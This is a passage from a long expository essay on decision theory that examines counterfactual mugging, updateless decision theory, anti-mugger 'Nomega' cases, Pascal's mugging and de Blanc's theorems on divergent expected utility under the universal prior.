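Defenders of paying can answer that people work out a decision theory in advance, to guide choices they have yet to face. The rule they would commit to now is therefore a fair test of the theory, and an agent that has adopted the rule will follow it when Omega asks. This is convincing for future muggings but less so for the one Nesov described, where you had never considered the matter before Omega asked. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes describing payment as "cooperating with your past self", which sceptics may find easier to accept, and treats this as a consideration separate from decision theory.

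One of Nesov's commenters offered an everyday version. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets remain, one of which must win. You are away, so a friend buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Another commenter thought you clearly owe it to him, and many people would agree. But repaying him also preserves the friendship and encourages future favours, and Nesov excluded such benefits. It is also unclear whether the friend, like Omega, would have withheld the prize from someone who would not have repaid him.

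Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure, which needs no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is either High or Low and may show it to her opponent, who then states a probability p that it is High. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws Low and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows a Low card, an opponent who understands how she plays will know that a hidden card is High, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws High, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, the opponent can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. The better policy therefore requires Alice to give up 25 cents when she draws Low in order to reduce her loss in the case where she draws High.

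### The symmetric version

Chris Leong and the LessWrong user cousin_it independently came up with the "counterfactual prisoner's dilemma", a version in which the benefits of paying are easier to see. Leong restates it in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks for $100 whichever way it fell. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

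| Policy | Outcome on heads | Outcome on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A UDT agent pays whether the coin lands heads or tails, and ends up with $9,900 either way. An agent that cares only about the branch it is in, and takes its behaviour in the other branch as fixed, refuses both times and ends up with nothing. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each version of the agent is $100 better off refusing, whatever the other version does, but both are better off if both pay.

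Paying only on tails gives the same outcomes as paying in Nesov's original problem. The symmetric version therefore combines two counterfactual muggings, one for each face of the coin. An agent that refuses both as pointless losses gives up a guaranteed $9,900.

Leong's later version has Omega ask for $1 and do $1 million of damage to anyone it predicts would have refused on the other result. One reader replied that the damage falls only on a hypothetical self, who doesn't exist. Another pointed out that Omega's prediction about that self is a fact about the actual world, and Omega acts on it there. Anyone who would refuse on both results therefore suffers the damage whichever one occurs.

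The best reply to the symmetric version is that a selfish agent, which cares only about its own branch, can pay too. If it reasons the same way about heads and tails, its decision to pay now is good evidence that it would have paid on the other result, and so that it will receive $10,000 in this world. Unequal stakes, say $100 on heads and $200 on tails, would weaken the link between the two decisions, but an agent could still accept that paying is right in a game where it collects the reward and deny that it is right in Nesov's, where it collects nothing. The symmetric version does show that an agent can lose money by ignoring what it would have done in worlds it has ruled out.

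A side bet could also turn Nesov's problem into a certain gain. Suppose an agent has a policy of paying, and before the toss it bets $5,050 on tails at even odds. On heads, it gets $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, for a net gain of $4,950. On tails, it pays $100 and wins the bet, for the same net gain. An agent with a policy of refusing can't guarantee any profit with bets at even odds. But an agent has to know about the toss in advance to place the bet, and in Nesov's problem it doesn't.

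### The case against paying

The simplest objection to paying is that the agent loses $100 and nobody gets anything in return. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski separates cases where this is true from cases where it isn't. In an "all-upside" case, the agent does better in the situation it faces by choosing as its earlier self would have chosen. The symmetric version is one such case. Counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case, in which the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. Demski concludes that the claim that paying has higher expected value is then "quite subjective", because it depends entirely on the prior. This is true even if Omega collects only once on the same toss.

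*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* adds a reason why the tails branch might object. If the possible branches bargained over a policy instead of adding up their utilities, the heads branch would have nothing to offer the tails branch in return for its $100, so the two would have no basis for a bargain over this one toss. In the symmetric version, each branch can offer the other $10,000.

Defenders of paying often reply that payers do better on average. That average includes the heads world, and the two sides disagree about whether the heads world should still count. Sceptics who leave it out also rely on a disputed assumption, that an agent should stop caring about worlds its observations have ruled out. Garrabrant, whom Leong quotes, says that as far as he knows every argument for utility relies on this assumption, and he thinks it is a mistake. Appeals to "winning" don't settle the dispute,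 because each side counts different worlds when deciding who has won.

An agent might instead pay because it cares about the heads world. *Disentangling four motivations* treats this as a separate reason for acting updatelessly, and it can apply even to an agent born into the problem. A contributor to *should logical probabilities be updateless too* likewise describes UDT's prior as encoding its creator's "degrees of caring" about different worlds. Suppose a dollar in the heads world matters w times as much as a dollar in the tails world. With Nesov's numbers, the agent should pay whenever w × 10,000 exceeds 100, so w only has to be above 1 per cent. If the prize were $101, w would have to exceed 99 per cent.

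But if paying depends on what the agent cares about, an agent that doesn't care about the heads world makes no mistake by refusing. By ruling out parallel branches, Nesov's postscript also removes the most natural reason to care about that world.

Another possible reason to pay is that you might be a simulation. Omega may predict your answer by running a copy of you and telling it that the coin landed tails. If you are that copy and you pay, the real you gets $10,000. An agent that cares about the real version of itself should pay if it thinks the probability that it is the copy is above 1/101. *Disentangling four motivations* notes that this subtly breaks the rule that Omega is honest, since Omega would be lying to the copy about the coin. The simulation argument also gives an updating agent a reason to pay, so it doesn't support UDT in particular.

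### Building the prior from the story

Both sides have so far assumed that UDT should start from two worlds with equal weights. Demski notes that people generally assume an agent's prior matches the probabilities in the problem description. This is easy in Newcomb's problem, for example, where a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one behind. A theorist can use that description directly as the prior. In Nesov's story, the theorist first has to remove the result of the toss. Demski considers this work "extremely important and worth studying", and points out that stating the prior as part of the problem can remove the ambiguity.

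When you choose, you know that Omega exists and is honest, and that the coin was fair and landed tails. Whether updateless decision theory pays depends on which of these facts the theorist includes in the prior.

| What the prior leaves open | Value of a policy of paying | UDT's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$100 | Refuse |
| The result of the toss | $4,950 | Pay |
| The result, and whether Omega exists (one chance in a million) | About half a cent | Pay |
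| The result, and whether Omega is honest (probability h) | 4,950h − 100(1 − h) dollars | Pay if h is above about 2 per cent |

If the prior already assigns probability 1 to tails, a UDT agent refuses for the same reason an updating agent does. If the prior leaves open both the coin's result and whether Omega exists, paying is worth less but is still the better policy, because both policies do equally well in worlds without a predictor. A world with Nomega, which rewards agents who would refuse Omega, would count against paying, but the thought experiment doesn't include one.

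The last row assumes that a dishonest Omega asks everyone for $100 and never pays. The 2 per cent threshold depends on the size of the prize. If Omega promised 10^30 dollars on heads, and each dollar was still worth one unit of utility, a UDT agent would pay even if it thought the chance that Omega was honest was only 3 in 10^28. An updating agent would still refuse, because it knows it will not receive the prize whether Omega is honest or lying.

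In a later discussion on LessWrong, Nesov said that UDT itself gives "no reason" for an agent to set aside its knowledge of the coin but keep its knowledge of Omega, since UDT is meant to set aside everything the agent knows. He said theorists set aside only the coin because this leaves a problem they can solve. Nesov also observed that the agent never has the beliefs this prior describes. Before the toss, the agent has not heard of Omega's game, and by the time it hears of the game, it also knows that the coin landed tails, so no earlier version of the agent was in a position to make the commitment it "would have made beforehand".

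Deciding what to forget is even harder when Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagines Omega offering a reward that you would have received if the second prime were 4. The second prime is 3, and an agent would have to forget some very simple arithmetic to give 4 any weight. Demski considers a less obvious case, where the outcome depends on whether some large number is prime. The agent knows various shortcuts for guessing this, and Demski sees no clear line between using too many of them and too few.

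How Omega chose the question matters too. If it always picks a false statement to attach the reward to, a policy of paying never earns the reward. If it is equally likely to choose true and false statements, paying may be a good policy even when the particular statement is absurd. Likewise, the $4,950 in the coin case depends on Omega being just as willing to play when the coin lands heads.

*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* poses a dilemma. You come to believe in Omega only when you meet it. If a UDT agent may update on that meeting, why not also on the result of the coin toss? If it may not update at all, its choice should depend on the prior it had before it learned anything about the world, and that prior need not resemble Nesov's story.

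Nesov replies that a thought experiment tests a particular feature of a decision theory, and that he made Omega trustworthy to keep other situations out of the calculation. If those situations still affect the answer, one should change the thought experiment. This is a good defence of using the two-world prior to show how UDT differs from updating, but it doesn't show that an agent with a different prior would pay. According to another reply in the discussion, which accepts this point, an agent with a broad prior, such as the universal prior, would pay Omega only because muggers like Omega are more likely to exist than beings with the opposite incentives.

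## Possible beings that reward refusal

A prior broad enough to include Omega also includes beings that reward people for refusing Omega. The standard example is Nomega, which pays $10,000 only to people who would refuse to give Omega the $100. If the prior gives Nomega enough weight, UDT recommends refusing. Someone who thinks it foolish to pay Omega can therefore accept UDT and dispute the prior.

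### The magic box

*The counterfactual anti-mugging*, a comment by Caspian under Nesov's original post, gives an early example. Nomega, who is as trustworthy as Omega, appears and describes counterfactual mugging to you. It predicts what you would have done if you had never met Nomega and Omega had asked you for $100. Without asking you any questions or offering you a choice, Nomega gives you $10,000 if you would have refused.

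Caspian then puts both beings in a magic box. A number p on the box gives the probability that Nomega comes out when you open it. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses its coin and plays its usual game. Before opening the box, you may commit yourself to a policy. Paying Omega earns $4,950 on average if Omega comes out and nothing if Nomega does, so it is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars. Refusing is worth 10,000p dollars. A UDT agent that takes its prior from the box therefore pays when

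4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p,

which holds when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331.

Refusing is the better policy if Nomega is more than about half as likely as Omega, because Nomega rewards every refuser while Omega rewards payers only on heads. If Nomega also tossed a coin before paying, it would have to be almost as likely as Omega. A commenter who worked through the same problem with stakes of 10 and 1 got a threshold probability of 9/29, or about 0.31, for Nomega and concluded that the usual explanations of why UDT pays Omega are "incomplete and misleading".

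Nomega does not have to be in the same world as Omega, because it can predict your answer to Omega in a world where Omega never appears. Another commenter had assumed that both must be present, and argued that Omega should dominate the decision because seeing Omega is surely more likely than seeing Omega while Nomega also watches. The commenter withdrew the argument after seeing the mistake.

Yudkowsky replied to Caspian that he would get the $10,000 only if Nomega predicted what he would do if he knew about Nomega, not what he would do if he didn't. That difference is real for a person, but a UDT agent with a universal prior can't be ignorant of Nomega in the same way. It may never have heard of such a being, but its prior covers every computable world, and it chose its response to Omega by adding up the consequences in all of them.

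### A prior with equal weights

In November 2020, a LessWrong contributor used Nomega to argue that UDT doesn't tell you to pay Omega at all. The contributor had changed sides on counterfactual mugging many times and kept coming back to the thought that giving away $100 for no real gain does not look like winning. Nomega offered a way to keep both the $100 and UDT. Before you have heard of either being, the argument runs, you have no reason to think one more likely than the other, so the prior should look like this:

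| World | Weight | Policy of paying Omega | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, coin lands heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, coin lands tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

This is Caspian's box with p at one half, well above the threshold, so a UDT agent refuses.

Several readers answered that Omega has appeared in front of you and Nomega has not. An updating agent can use that fact, but it refuses to pay Omega anyway. A UDT agent that sees the coin land tails still counts the world where it landed heads, so it must also count the world where Nomega appears, in the same way.

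One reader tried to defend the asymmetry with the red and green buttons example, in which a UDT agent follows the sign it sees because its response changes nothing in worlds with the other sign. The contributor pointed out that Nomega pays according to how the agent would respond to Omega, so the agent's response does change what happens in the Nomega world.

The contributor also had doubts. Omega seemed to the contributor more likely to exist than Nomega, but the contributor knew no formal way to say why, and wrote that the problem was "starting to smell a lot like Pascal's Wager".

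### Excluding Nomega by stipulation

In *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a participant named Paul argued for paying on the grounds that muggers are more likely than anti-muggers. Another commenter objected that these probabilities are not the only quantities that matter. For example, doubling Nomega's reward from $10,000 to $20,000 would lower the threshold in Caspian's box from 0.331 to about 0.198. The commenter added that nobody knows nearly enough to predict which policy UDT would choose under a given prior, and that this casts doubt on the theory's usefulness.

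Nesov preferred to exclude anti-muggers by stipulating that Omega is trustworthy. But the agent chose its policy using its original prior, so coming to trust Omega later can't affect that policy.

A separate LessWrong discussion explored whether better evidence could fix this. Its author reported getting Nesov to admit that he didn't know what he would do if he met Omega in real life. In the author's first scenario, Omega appears, proves that a rival called Upsilon does not exist, and asks for the $100. In the second, Upsilon appears, proves that Omega does not exist, and rewards you only if you would have refused Omega in the first. Both proofs can be sound, because each is about the world in which you hear it. But if Omega's proof persuades you to pay in the first scenario, you lose Upsilon's reward in the second.

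A defender of the thought experiment replied that Omega would have to prove the stronger claim that Upsilon has almost no weight in any of the possible worlds. The author took this to mean that Omega must show that the agent's prior had made Upsilon less likely than Omega all along, and called it a "very tall order". It is hard to see how Omega could show this. UDT never lowers the weight of a world because of what it has observed, so evidence about the agent's surroundings would not help. An agent might discover by calculation that its prior had favoured Omega from the start, but then the prior settles the question whether or not Omega is honest.

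Nesov also objected that the 2020 argument proves too much. If a theorist may add Nomega, they may also add a being that pays $50,000 to anyone who would pay Omega, or one that rewards people for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, or for cooperating in it. Adding such beings could justify any verdict on any thought experiment. The person who devised the Upsilon scenarios had noticed the same thing about Newcomb's problem, where one can invent a being that rewards people who would take both boxes.

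The 2020 contributor thought the cases differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, worrying about a random god would be a kind of Pascal's wager, so you ignore the god and play the game. With Omega, committing to pay is already a bet on a random god, so you should ignore that god too and not commit. Nesov replied that expected utility gives no special status to doing nothing, since refusing is also a policy and arbitrary Nomegas make its value as arbitrary as the value of paying.

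Excluding Nomega keeps thought experiments usable as tests of UDT, but an agent that has to act can't drop a possibility from its prior just because it makes the calculation awkward.

A contributor to the 2020 discussion compared how outside events can spoil a model. For causal and evidential decision theory, an outside event is like a refrigerator falling from the sky onto the experimental apparatus. For UDT, it is more like a funding agency that only pays for experiments with politically acceptable results. The experimenters know this and adjust their results, so the agency affects the experiment without being present in the laboratory. The contributor thought it reasonable to leave both kinds of interference out of a model, while accepting that both can happen.

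Another commenter observed that outside influences matter more when the decision problem is improbable. If worlds with Omega have a total weight of one in a million, Nomegas with a total weight of one in two million are enough to make refusing the better policy. If Omega's weight is 10^−30, Nomegas need a weight of only about 5 × 10^−31. A broad prior would give a being as strange as Omega very little weight, so other strange beings with similarly small weights could change the verdict.

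For some agents, a specified prior is accurate. In *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one contributor gives the example of a program that learns to beat a fixed opponent at chess. The program reasons about positions and moves and doesn't need the concept of a physical world, so Nomega never appears in its calculations. The contributor adds that such a system may start to care about the real world if it is given enough data from it.

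### Do unspecified Nomegas cancel out?

Nesov also gave a reason why a broad prior might not cause trouble. If nobody specifies which Nomegas exist, their possible incentives are "all over the place", so rewards for paying and rewards for refusing should almost certainly cancel. A commenter under Caspian's post had already invented an opposing being, MetaOmega, which gives you $10,000 if and only if Nomega would have given you nothing, and so rewards people who would pay Omega. If MetaOmega has the same weight as Nomega, their rewards cancel and the choice depends only on Omega's own $4,950.

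Someone in the Upsilon discussion tried to turn this into a general argument. Any being that treats people differently depending on whether they would pay Omega has a "dual", which treats payers the way the first being treats refusers, and vice versa. If the prior gives a being and its dual equal weight, whatever an agent expects to gain from one by paying, it expects to lose from the other. Omega's own dual would tell Omega's story and then do the opposite. Since Omega is honest by assumption, we can give this lying dual negligible weight. Omega is then the only being whose effect isn't cancelled, so the agent should pay.

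The critic in that discussion objected to the use of honesty. If the agent can tell honest beings from liars and favours the honest ones, Omega won't be the only exception. Some of the other beings will be liars with honest duals or honest beings with lying duals, and those pairs will no longer balance. The proposer tried to repair the argument with a dual that also reverses its own story, truthfully announcing that it rewards people who would refuse to pay it. But as the critic pointed out, such a being cares how you respond to its own request, not Omega's, so it can't cancel anything that depends on your response to Omega.

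The proposer was also uneasy about symmetry that is only approximate, particularly when the stakes are high, and a small calculation supports this concern. Suppose that all the beings who reward a particular answer to Omega together have a million times Omega's weight, and that each can give $10,000. If they favour refusing over paying by just one part in two million, their influence cancels Omega's. "Almost certainly cancel" is therefore not enough, because the balance has to be far more exact than anyone has given a reason to expect.

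### Is Nomega more complicated than Omega?

Under the universal prior, a being's weight depends on how many bits it takes to describe the world that contains it. A commenter on the 2020 post used this to argue that Omega should far outweigh Nomega. Suppose Omega and Nomega each take 1,000 bits to describe. Nomega might care about your behaviour in any of countless situations, so specifying the one where Omega asks you for money takes about another 1,000 bits. That Nomega therefore has a weight of 2^−2,000, compared with 2^−1,000 for Omega.

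The 2020 contributor replied that Nomega does not need to simulate a world with Omega in it, since one can often predict what a program will do without running it. The commenter answered that a description of Nomega has to include the situation it is reasoning about, however it makes its prediction. The commenter also gave a more modest estimate, in which describing Nomega takes only 100 bits more than describing Omega.

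If Nomega paid its usual $10,000, even a small gap in length would be enough for the agent to pay Omega. With one extra bit, Nomega has half of Omega's weight, so its reward counts for $5,000 and refusing still narrowly beats Omega's offer, which is worth $4,950. With two extra bits, the reward counts for only $2,500 and the agent pays. With 100 extra bits, it counts for less than 10^−26 dollars. The gap is not guaranteed, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, but a being defined by its reaction to Omega would take longer to describe in most natural programming languages.

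The size of the reward causes more trouble. If Nomega takes k extra bits and pays R dollars, a UDT agent refuses Omega when R/2^k is greater than 4,950, that is, when

R > 4,950 × 2^k.

| Extra bits needed to describe Nomega | Its weight as a share of Omega's | Reward above which UDT refuses Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $9,900 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $19,800 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | About $5 million |
| 100 | About 8 × 10^−31 | About 6 × 10^33 dollars |
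| 1,000 | About 9 × 10^−302 | About 5 × 10^304 dollars |

Nobody on Earth could pay 6 × 10^33 dollars, but the universal prior includes worlds with far greater resources, and the reward could be happy days or lives instead of money. A larger reward takes some extra bits to describe, but not many. Suppose that specifying a reward of 10^100 units takes another 100 bits, for a total of 200. The threshold rises to about 8 × 10^63, which is still far below 10^100. The complexity reply therefore works as long as rewards are modest, or at least limited. If they have no limit, some Nomega will always offer enough to make up for the length of its description.

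A UDT agent might still pay, because the same prior contains versions of MetaOmega that offer 10^100 units to people who would pay Omega, and these take about as many bits to describe as the corresponding Nomegas. The agent pays if MetaOmega's description is even one bit shorter than Nomega's, and refuses if it is one bit longer. Either way, Omega's coin, its $100 and its $10,000 no longer affect the decision. The decision now depends on enormous rewards from beings that the agent has never met and considers extremely unlikely, which makes counterfactual mugging a form of Pascal's mugging.

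### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan develop cancellation as a reply to Pascal's mugging in a dialogue that continues Bostrom's. Their Pascal first tries to protect himself by assigning lower probabilities to larger promised rewards. The mugger then brings in a more powerful Boss, who multiplies the reward faster than Pascal's probabilities fall. Pascal can make his probabilities fall even faster, and the mugger concedes that this would work mathematically. But the mugger asks what reason Pascal has to do this, other than wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal has none.

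A stranger then suggests that one of the mugger's friends might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for declining. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has insisted all evening that everything possible deserves some probability. Pascal thinks a reward for declining is no less likely than the mugger keeping his word.

Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger tricks Pascal by bringing one remote possibility into his calculation and leaving out the matching possibilities that favor refusing. In their view, Pascal should pair each unlikely benefit of handing over the wallet with an equally probable and equally valuable benefit of keeping it, so he can ignore both.

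Their rule applies only where there is symmetry, not wherever a probability is small. In the dialogue, the mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any moment, and that one can divide this risk into moments a quadrillionth of a second apart, each with a negligible probability. Pascal still has good reason to step back, because doing so makes a blow less likely at each of those moments. Likewise, he should count the slight harm his car does to the climate, since a drive is more likely to make the world worse than better. So Hiller and Hasan keep standard expected utility theory and do not need a rule that discards small probabilities.

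Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of solution in *Pascal’s Mugging*, on the ground that any difference between the tiny probabilities would dominate the decision. To see how exact the symmetry must be, let t be the probability that the mugger delivers V if the agent pays, and let a be the probability that an anti-mugger delivers V if the agent refuses. With a price of c, an agent pays when

(t − a) · V > c.

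With the figures used earlier for an updating agent (t = 10^−20, V = 10^30 and a price of $5), the agent does better to keep the $5 only if a is no more than 5 × 10^−30 below t, so the two probabilities must agree to within one part in two billion. If the anti-mugger is 0.1 per cent less likely than the honest mugger, paying gains about 10 million units in expectation. If the mugger raises his promise to 10^60 without becoming less believable, the probabilities must agree to within one part in 2 × 10^39.

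An imbalance in the other direction would stop the agent from paying, but the agent still would not act sensibly. If it believes the anti-mugger is 0.1 per cent more likely, it will value refusing a mugger about 10 million units more than paying one, so it will have a strong reason to seek out muggers to refuse.

Commenters under Yudkowsky's post argued over whether the mugger's threat makes refusing more likely to cause the harm than paying. One compared the threat to typing the letters QWERTYUIOP, which might cause enormous suffering in some world that is simulating ours but might just as well prevent it, so nobody worries about typing them. Another replied that the mugger's case is different "because he said so", and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third objected that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so either facts about ordinary people may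 not apply to him or he began the conversation with a lie. In response, it was argued that the link between words and deeds may be weaker among thinking beings in general but should still be above zero, which is enough for Yudkowsky's argument because it needs only a slight difference between the two probabilities.

Hiller and Hasan argue that a being with such powers would have little need of Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request for it is evidence that he lacks them. This is a good reason to lower t, but not to think that t and a are equal. If frauds are a thousand times more likely than magicians to ask for a wallet, t falls by a factor of about a thousand. The anti-mugger has asked for nothing, so a may not fall at all, which leaves an imbalance in favour of refusing.

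Hiller and Hasan's better defence is that the probabilities are Pascal's own. Some of these remote possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but Pascal has no reason to give one set a higher total than the other. The stranger concedes that if the totals were different, Pascal might have to accept the offer. This seems a fair account of someone who judges by rough impressions and can't tell which total is higher. But if he treats the totals as equal only out of ignorance, that judgement will not survive much thought, since any small piece of evidence about the mugger's honesty could make one higher.

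Cancellation helps even less with the kind of AI that worried Yudkowsky, which assigns probabilities by description length. Two programs might be identical except that one rewards paying and the other rewards refusing. If one is a single bit longer, it has half the weight of the other, so cancelling the two removes only half of the larger expected payoff, and the remainder is still astronomical.

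Some cases have no natural counterpart. Hiller and Hasan discuss Balfour's argument that, under expected utility theory, the mugging would oblige people to devote every decision, however minor, to the long-term wellbeing of humanity. They say their own argument answers Balfour only to the extent that the tiny risks to future people are symmetrical, and they believe some of them are. It would be hard to claim symmetry for Yudkowsky's physicist, whose equations give a specific reason to think that one course of action leads to a vast future population.

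### Anti-muggers in worlds without a mugger

An anti-mugger that predicts a UDT agent's response to the mugger can also make that response matter in worlds where the agent never hears the mugger's claim, as Nomega does. The earlier argument that a UDT agent pays exactly when an updating agent pays assumed that the response has no effect in such worlds.

Suppose the prior gives a weight of 10^−22 to worlds where no mugger ever appears, but a predictor gives 10^30 units to anyone who would have refused one. An updating agent that meets a mugger knows it is not in such a world, so it ignores the predictor, values the offer at 10 billion units and pays. A UDT agent still counts the predictor because it evaluates policies by its prior. By that prior, paying gains 10^−24 × 10^30 = 1 million units from honest muggers, and refusing gains 10^−22 × 10^30 = 100 million units from the predictor, so it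 refuses.

If the predictor rewards payers instead, the same agent hands over its $5 even when it is certain the mugger is lying. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski warns that a broad prior may lead UDT to obey "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". A commenter objected that an updating agent can have much the same problem, since it might never eat an apple because it believes a god will reward abstainers after death. But that god has to be consistent with everything the updating agent has seen, while the UDT agent's predictor can conflict with what the UDT agent has seen.

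## Expected utility under the universal prior

The examples so far have involved one or two muggers or anti-muggers at a time, each with a fixed payoff. The universal prior includes all of them at once, with every payoff that a program can specify, and their contributions to expected utility have no finite total. An agent with unbounded utility therefore has no expected utilities to compare, which is a worse problem than making a bad bet on a stranger.

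### Short programs with enormous payoffs

Suppose that for every k there is a world with a k-bit program and a payoff of 2^(2^k) units. Each extra bit halves the world's weight but squares its payoff.

| Length of program | Weight | Payoff | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 256 | 32 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | About 4.3 billion | 2^27, or about 134 million |
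| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | About 1.8 × 10^308 | 2^1014, or about 1.8 × 10^305 |

No 10-bit program could describe a world with people in it, but a realistic minimum length only delays the growth in the contributions. Suppose any inhabited world takes a million bits to describe, plus the k bits. The contributions are negligible up to k = 19. At k = 20, the payoff is 2^1,048,576 and the weight is 2^−1,000,020, so the contribution is 2^48,556. These payoffs are tiny next to Yudkowsky's 3↑↑↑↑3, which a short program can also specify.

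The sum diverges with or without a mugger. The prior already includes worlds with vast payoffs, and the mugger only draws attention to one of them. These worlds affect the expected utility of eating breakfast as much as that of handing over $5.

### De Blanc's theorems

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that the problem extends beyond Pascal's mugging. He considered an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. The agent's utility depends on the numbers it gets back, and it assigns nonzero probability to every computable environment consistent with its results so far. Under these assumptions, a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

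A later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), covers an agent that acts and observes over many rounds. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The prior gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities.
2. Utility depends only on the sequence of the agent's perceptions.
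3. A program can find finite runs of perceptions that guarantee utility above any level one cares to name. Every computable utility function with no upper bound meets this condition.

The expected utility of any policy is then either positive infinity or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility must also be either negative infinity or undefined, so it is undefined.

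The proof constructs worlds whose payoffs outrun their probabilities.

1. List all the programs that take a number and may return one. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns for the input 0, ignoring those that never finish.
2. B overtakes every computable function f infinitely often. Otherwise f plus some constant would always stay above B. One could then write a program that finds its own position m in the list and returns f(m) plus that constant. But B(m) is at least as large as anything the mth program returns, which is a contradiction.
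3. For each program in the list that finishes, construct a world that repeats everything the agent has observed so far, runs the program to get a number, and then shows the agent perceptions guaranteed to be worth at least that number.
4. The lower limit on this world's probability is computable from the program's position in the list, and so is 1 divided by that limit. By step 2, B exceeds this quantity infinitely often, and each time there is a world whose payoff multiplied by its probability is at least 1.
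5. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot settle on a finite value.

No program can compute B, a relative of the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest output that a program of a given size can produce before it stops.

More evidence does not help, because the constructed worlds agree with everything the agent has seen, and conditioning on it can only make those worlds more probable.

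A stronger preference for simplicity does not make the expected utility sum converge either. De Blanc's example is a prior that weights the nth program in a list in proportion to 2^−n. A 100-bit program comes somewhere around position 2^100, so its weight is around 2 to the power of −2^100, far below the 2^−100 it gets from the universal prior. The sum still diverges, because the theorem holds for weights that shrink at any rate a program can calculate.

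De Blanc lists four ways to escape the result. An agent could care about something other than its perceptions, so that the theorem no longer applies. It could have an uncomputable utility function, such as the length of the shortest program that would generate its perceptions. This function is unbounded, but de Blanc notes that its expected value is finite. With his example prior, this is because a world cannot produce perceptions much more complicated than its own program and the agent's policy together. But few people would want an AI to value complexity for its own sake. The agent could also consider fewer worlds, which means being certain that the rest do not exist. Finally, de Blanc thinks the simplest approach may be to bound utility, which guarantees convergence.

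In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI, which maximizes a sum of rewards, to a much wider class of utility functions. They proved that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of a history determines its value to any desired precision. Their agents have finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, which makes every continuous utility function bounded. The result therefore does not conflict with de Blanc's, which concerns unbounded utility functions.

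### What is left of the ranking of policies

UDT ranks policies by the sum of P(w) · U(w, π) over all worlds. De Blanc's theorem concerns sums of this kind, and it holds whether the agent computes the sum after some observations, as an updating agent does, or before any, as a UDT agent does. If every policy has infinite expected utility, then all policies tie, including paying the mugger and refusing. If the expected utilities are undefined, they can't be used to compare policies at all. Under de Blanc's conditions, then, UDT recommends neither paying nor refusing.

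Earlier calculations avoided large totals by comparing two policies world by world and dropping the worlds where they did equally well. This removes the worlds in de Blanc's proof, where the agent perceives the same things whatever it does. But programs slightly longer than the ones for those worlds can deliver the same payoffs only to agents who would pay the mugger, or only to agents who would refuse. The sum of the differences between the two policies then has infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1, so it does not converge either.

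A real computer would have to stop adding terms at some point, and where it stops could determine whether the agent pays. If the largest term from programs of up to 2,000 bits comes from one that rewards paying, an agent that stops there pays. If a 2,001-bit program gives a far larger reward for refusing, an agent that also counts that program refuses. More computing usually brings an approximation closer to the right answer, but it can't here because the full sum has no defined value.

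### Utility over worlds instead of perceptions

UDT usually doesn't meet de Blanc's second condition. *Towards a New Decision Theory* defines utility over the execution histories of whole programs, so an agent can care about what happens to people it will never observe. De Blanc calls the reliance on perceptions perhaps the most questionable assumption in his paper, and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. Without that assumption, he writes, whether expected utility converges depends on the utility function.

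Expected utility under the universal prior still diverges for the utility functions that make Pascal's mugging a problem. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes an agent that values happy lives in proportion to their number, and a world that fits any evidence the agent might have. The program for this world contains a complete record of the agent's observations and plays it back. It then simulates one long happy human life m↑↑↑m times.

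The record and the simulation take a huge but fixed number of bits, C. Choosing m takes only about log₂ m more, so the world's weight is about (2^−C)/m. Even if C is a trillion, the payoff at m = 3 is 3↑↑↑3 lives, which far outweighs this tiny probability. Each larger m adds a far larger term, so the sum diverges for every decision.

UDT makes the construction easier. The program needs the record only to match what an updating agent has observed, so for a UDT agent it can omit the record and be much shorter. To make the payoff depend on the agent's policy, the program can run the agent's algorithm on the input "a stranger asks for $5" and create the happy lives only if the output is to pay.

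People who doubt that a second identical life adds any value would reject this example. But its author points out that the program could instead search through possible worlds until it finds one with provably enormous utility, and run it. This works against any agent that cares about worlds, unless its utility is bounded or no program can recognise the worlds it values most.

Dai's post also allows a more general kind of preference, a single utility function over the histories of all the programs together, which removes the weighted sum over worlds. However, the agent still has to guess how those programs would run, and Dai has it maximise expected utility over its guesses. If the combined utility is unbounded, that expectation can diverge too.

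### Unbounded utility without the universal prior

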